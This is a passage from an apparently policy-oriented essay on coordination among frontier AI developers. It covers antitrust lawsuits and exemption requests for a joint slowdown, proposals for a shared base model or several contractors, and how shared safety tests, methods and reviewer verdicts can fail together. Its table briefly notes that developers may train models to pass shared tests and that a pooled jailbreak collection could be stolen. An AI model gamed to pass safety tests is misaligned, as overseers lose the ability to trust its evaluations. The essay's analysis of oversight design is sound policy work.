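*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to the companies deciding together to slow down. The suit may fail because public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract would be. Even so, the threat of more such suits could make company lawyers cautious about harmless cooperation.

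In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support and asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by the time Amodei made his request.

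The companies' later request seems to have been wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means keeping new competitors out. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want safety talks to go ahead without an exemption.

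Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify rules that restrict competition. The Justice Department raised a similar concern in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

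Another specialist thought regulators should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. A private pact to slow AI would face the same difficulty, even if its members were sincere about safety.

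Sharing jailbreaks, accident reports or test results is much easier to defend, because it doesn't limit how hard the companies can compete. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For example, a 1984 law limits the damages that registered research ventures can owe, which could help a shared institute. In 2015 Congress also passed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

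Officials are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines could settle most doubts about sharing information. A common limit on the speed of AI development is better left to Congress, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

### One base model or several contractors

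Under Davidson and Hadshar's more limited version of consolidation, private companies would adapt one project's models, so they would share much more. Davidson proposes that the project supply more than five companies and be barred from selling anything itself. The project would train the models further only where its pre-training or safety tests required it. This would end the race among Western developers without giving one seller a monopoly over customers.

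The companies would probably find faults that the project's staff had missed. But they could not repair a fault from pre-training, and customers would have no separately trained model to use in the meantime. The project could also train AI agents to help with its own research, and the companies might never see them. Davidson is unsure whether anyone could reliably keep such a project within its limits.

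MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, which allows his international project to hire several companies, could preserve more independence. If each contractor pre-trained its own models, the project would have several model lineages and technical staffs under one budget and a single authority that could stop the work. But his examples of major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes do not include the choice of contractors. If a simple majority were enough, the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could alone decide to keep only one contractor.

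A second contractor can be worth its cost, as NASA found with its crew capsules. In 2014 the agency hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's capsule had thruster problems on its first crewed flight, in 2024, and NASA judged it too risky for the return journey. The two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule. An AI project with two contractors would gain the same protection only if either could keep working when the other had to stop, so they should not share a base model.

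### What to share and what to keep apart

Sharing safety methods can also spread errors. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. The computers belonged to organisations that had little in common except that they had bought the same software. If every AI developer adopted the same safety method, a hidden flaw could cause it to fail for all of them, even if they remained separate companies.

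Tests are safer to share, provided that companies add each other's tests to their own. Suppose three companies each have a set of tests that misses 40 percent of dangerous faults, and the sets miss faults independently of each other. Used together, the three sets would miss only 6.4 percent (0.4³). If a quarter of each set's misses were faults that all three sets miss, the figure would still be only about 13 percent. But if the companies replaced the three sets with one industry standard of the same quality, they would all miss the same 40 percent of faults.

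Reviewers' judgements lose value when they hear each other's verdicts before deciding. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe model. If they decide separately, all three accept it 0.8 percent of the time. If the second and third reviewers hear the first one's verdict, and each has a 50 percent chance of adopting it and otherwise decides separately, all three accept the model 7.2 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.6²), nine times as often. Reviewers can avoid most of this increase by writing down their conclusions before they compare them.

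AI developers could adopt a new safety method in stages, with one or two companies using it for a full training cycle while the others watch for problems. CrowdStrike promised to release updates this way after one of the same kind proved faulty. Staging would delay a good method's benefits, so it makes most sense for methods that are hard to reverse or that replace an existing safeguard.

| What developers could share | Best time to share it | Main danger |
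|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses | At once | Details may help attackers |
| Tests | Before the next model's release, with some held back | Developers may train models to pass them |
| Results of failed experiments | As soon as the team has checked them | Others may abandon a good method after one unlucky trial |
| New safety methods | After a trial at one or two companies | One hidden flaw could reach everyone |
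| Verdicts on whether a model is safe | After each reviewer has recorded one | Reviewers may defer to each other |
| Feedback data and the reward models built from it | Rarely | Models may acquire the same biases |

A shared collection of tests and jailbreaks would also be a tempting target, since one theft could expose weaknesses in every company's models. The companies could divide the collection among several hosts, or let a neutral body run the most dangerous tests and report only the results.

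Recording verdicts separately would also help measure how often AI companies make the same errors of judgement. Safety teams from several companies could review the same evidence about one model and seal their conclusions before comparing them. Their disagreements would provide a first estimate, and later incidents would show which teams had been right. The companies would not need to merge or share a training method, and they probably would not need an antitrust exemption as long as each still decided for itself what to release.
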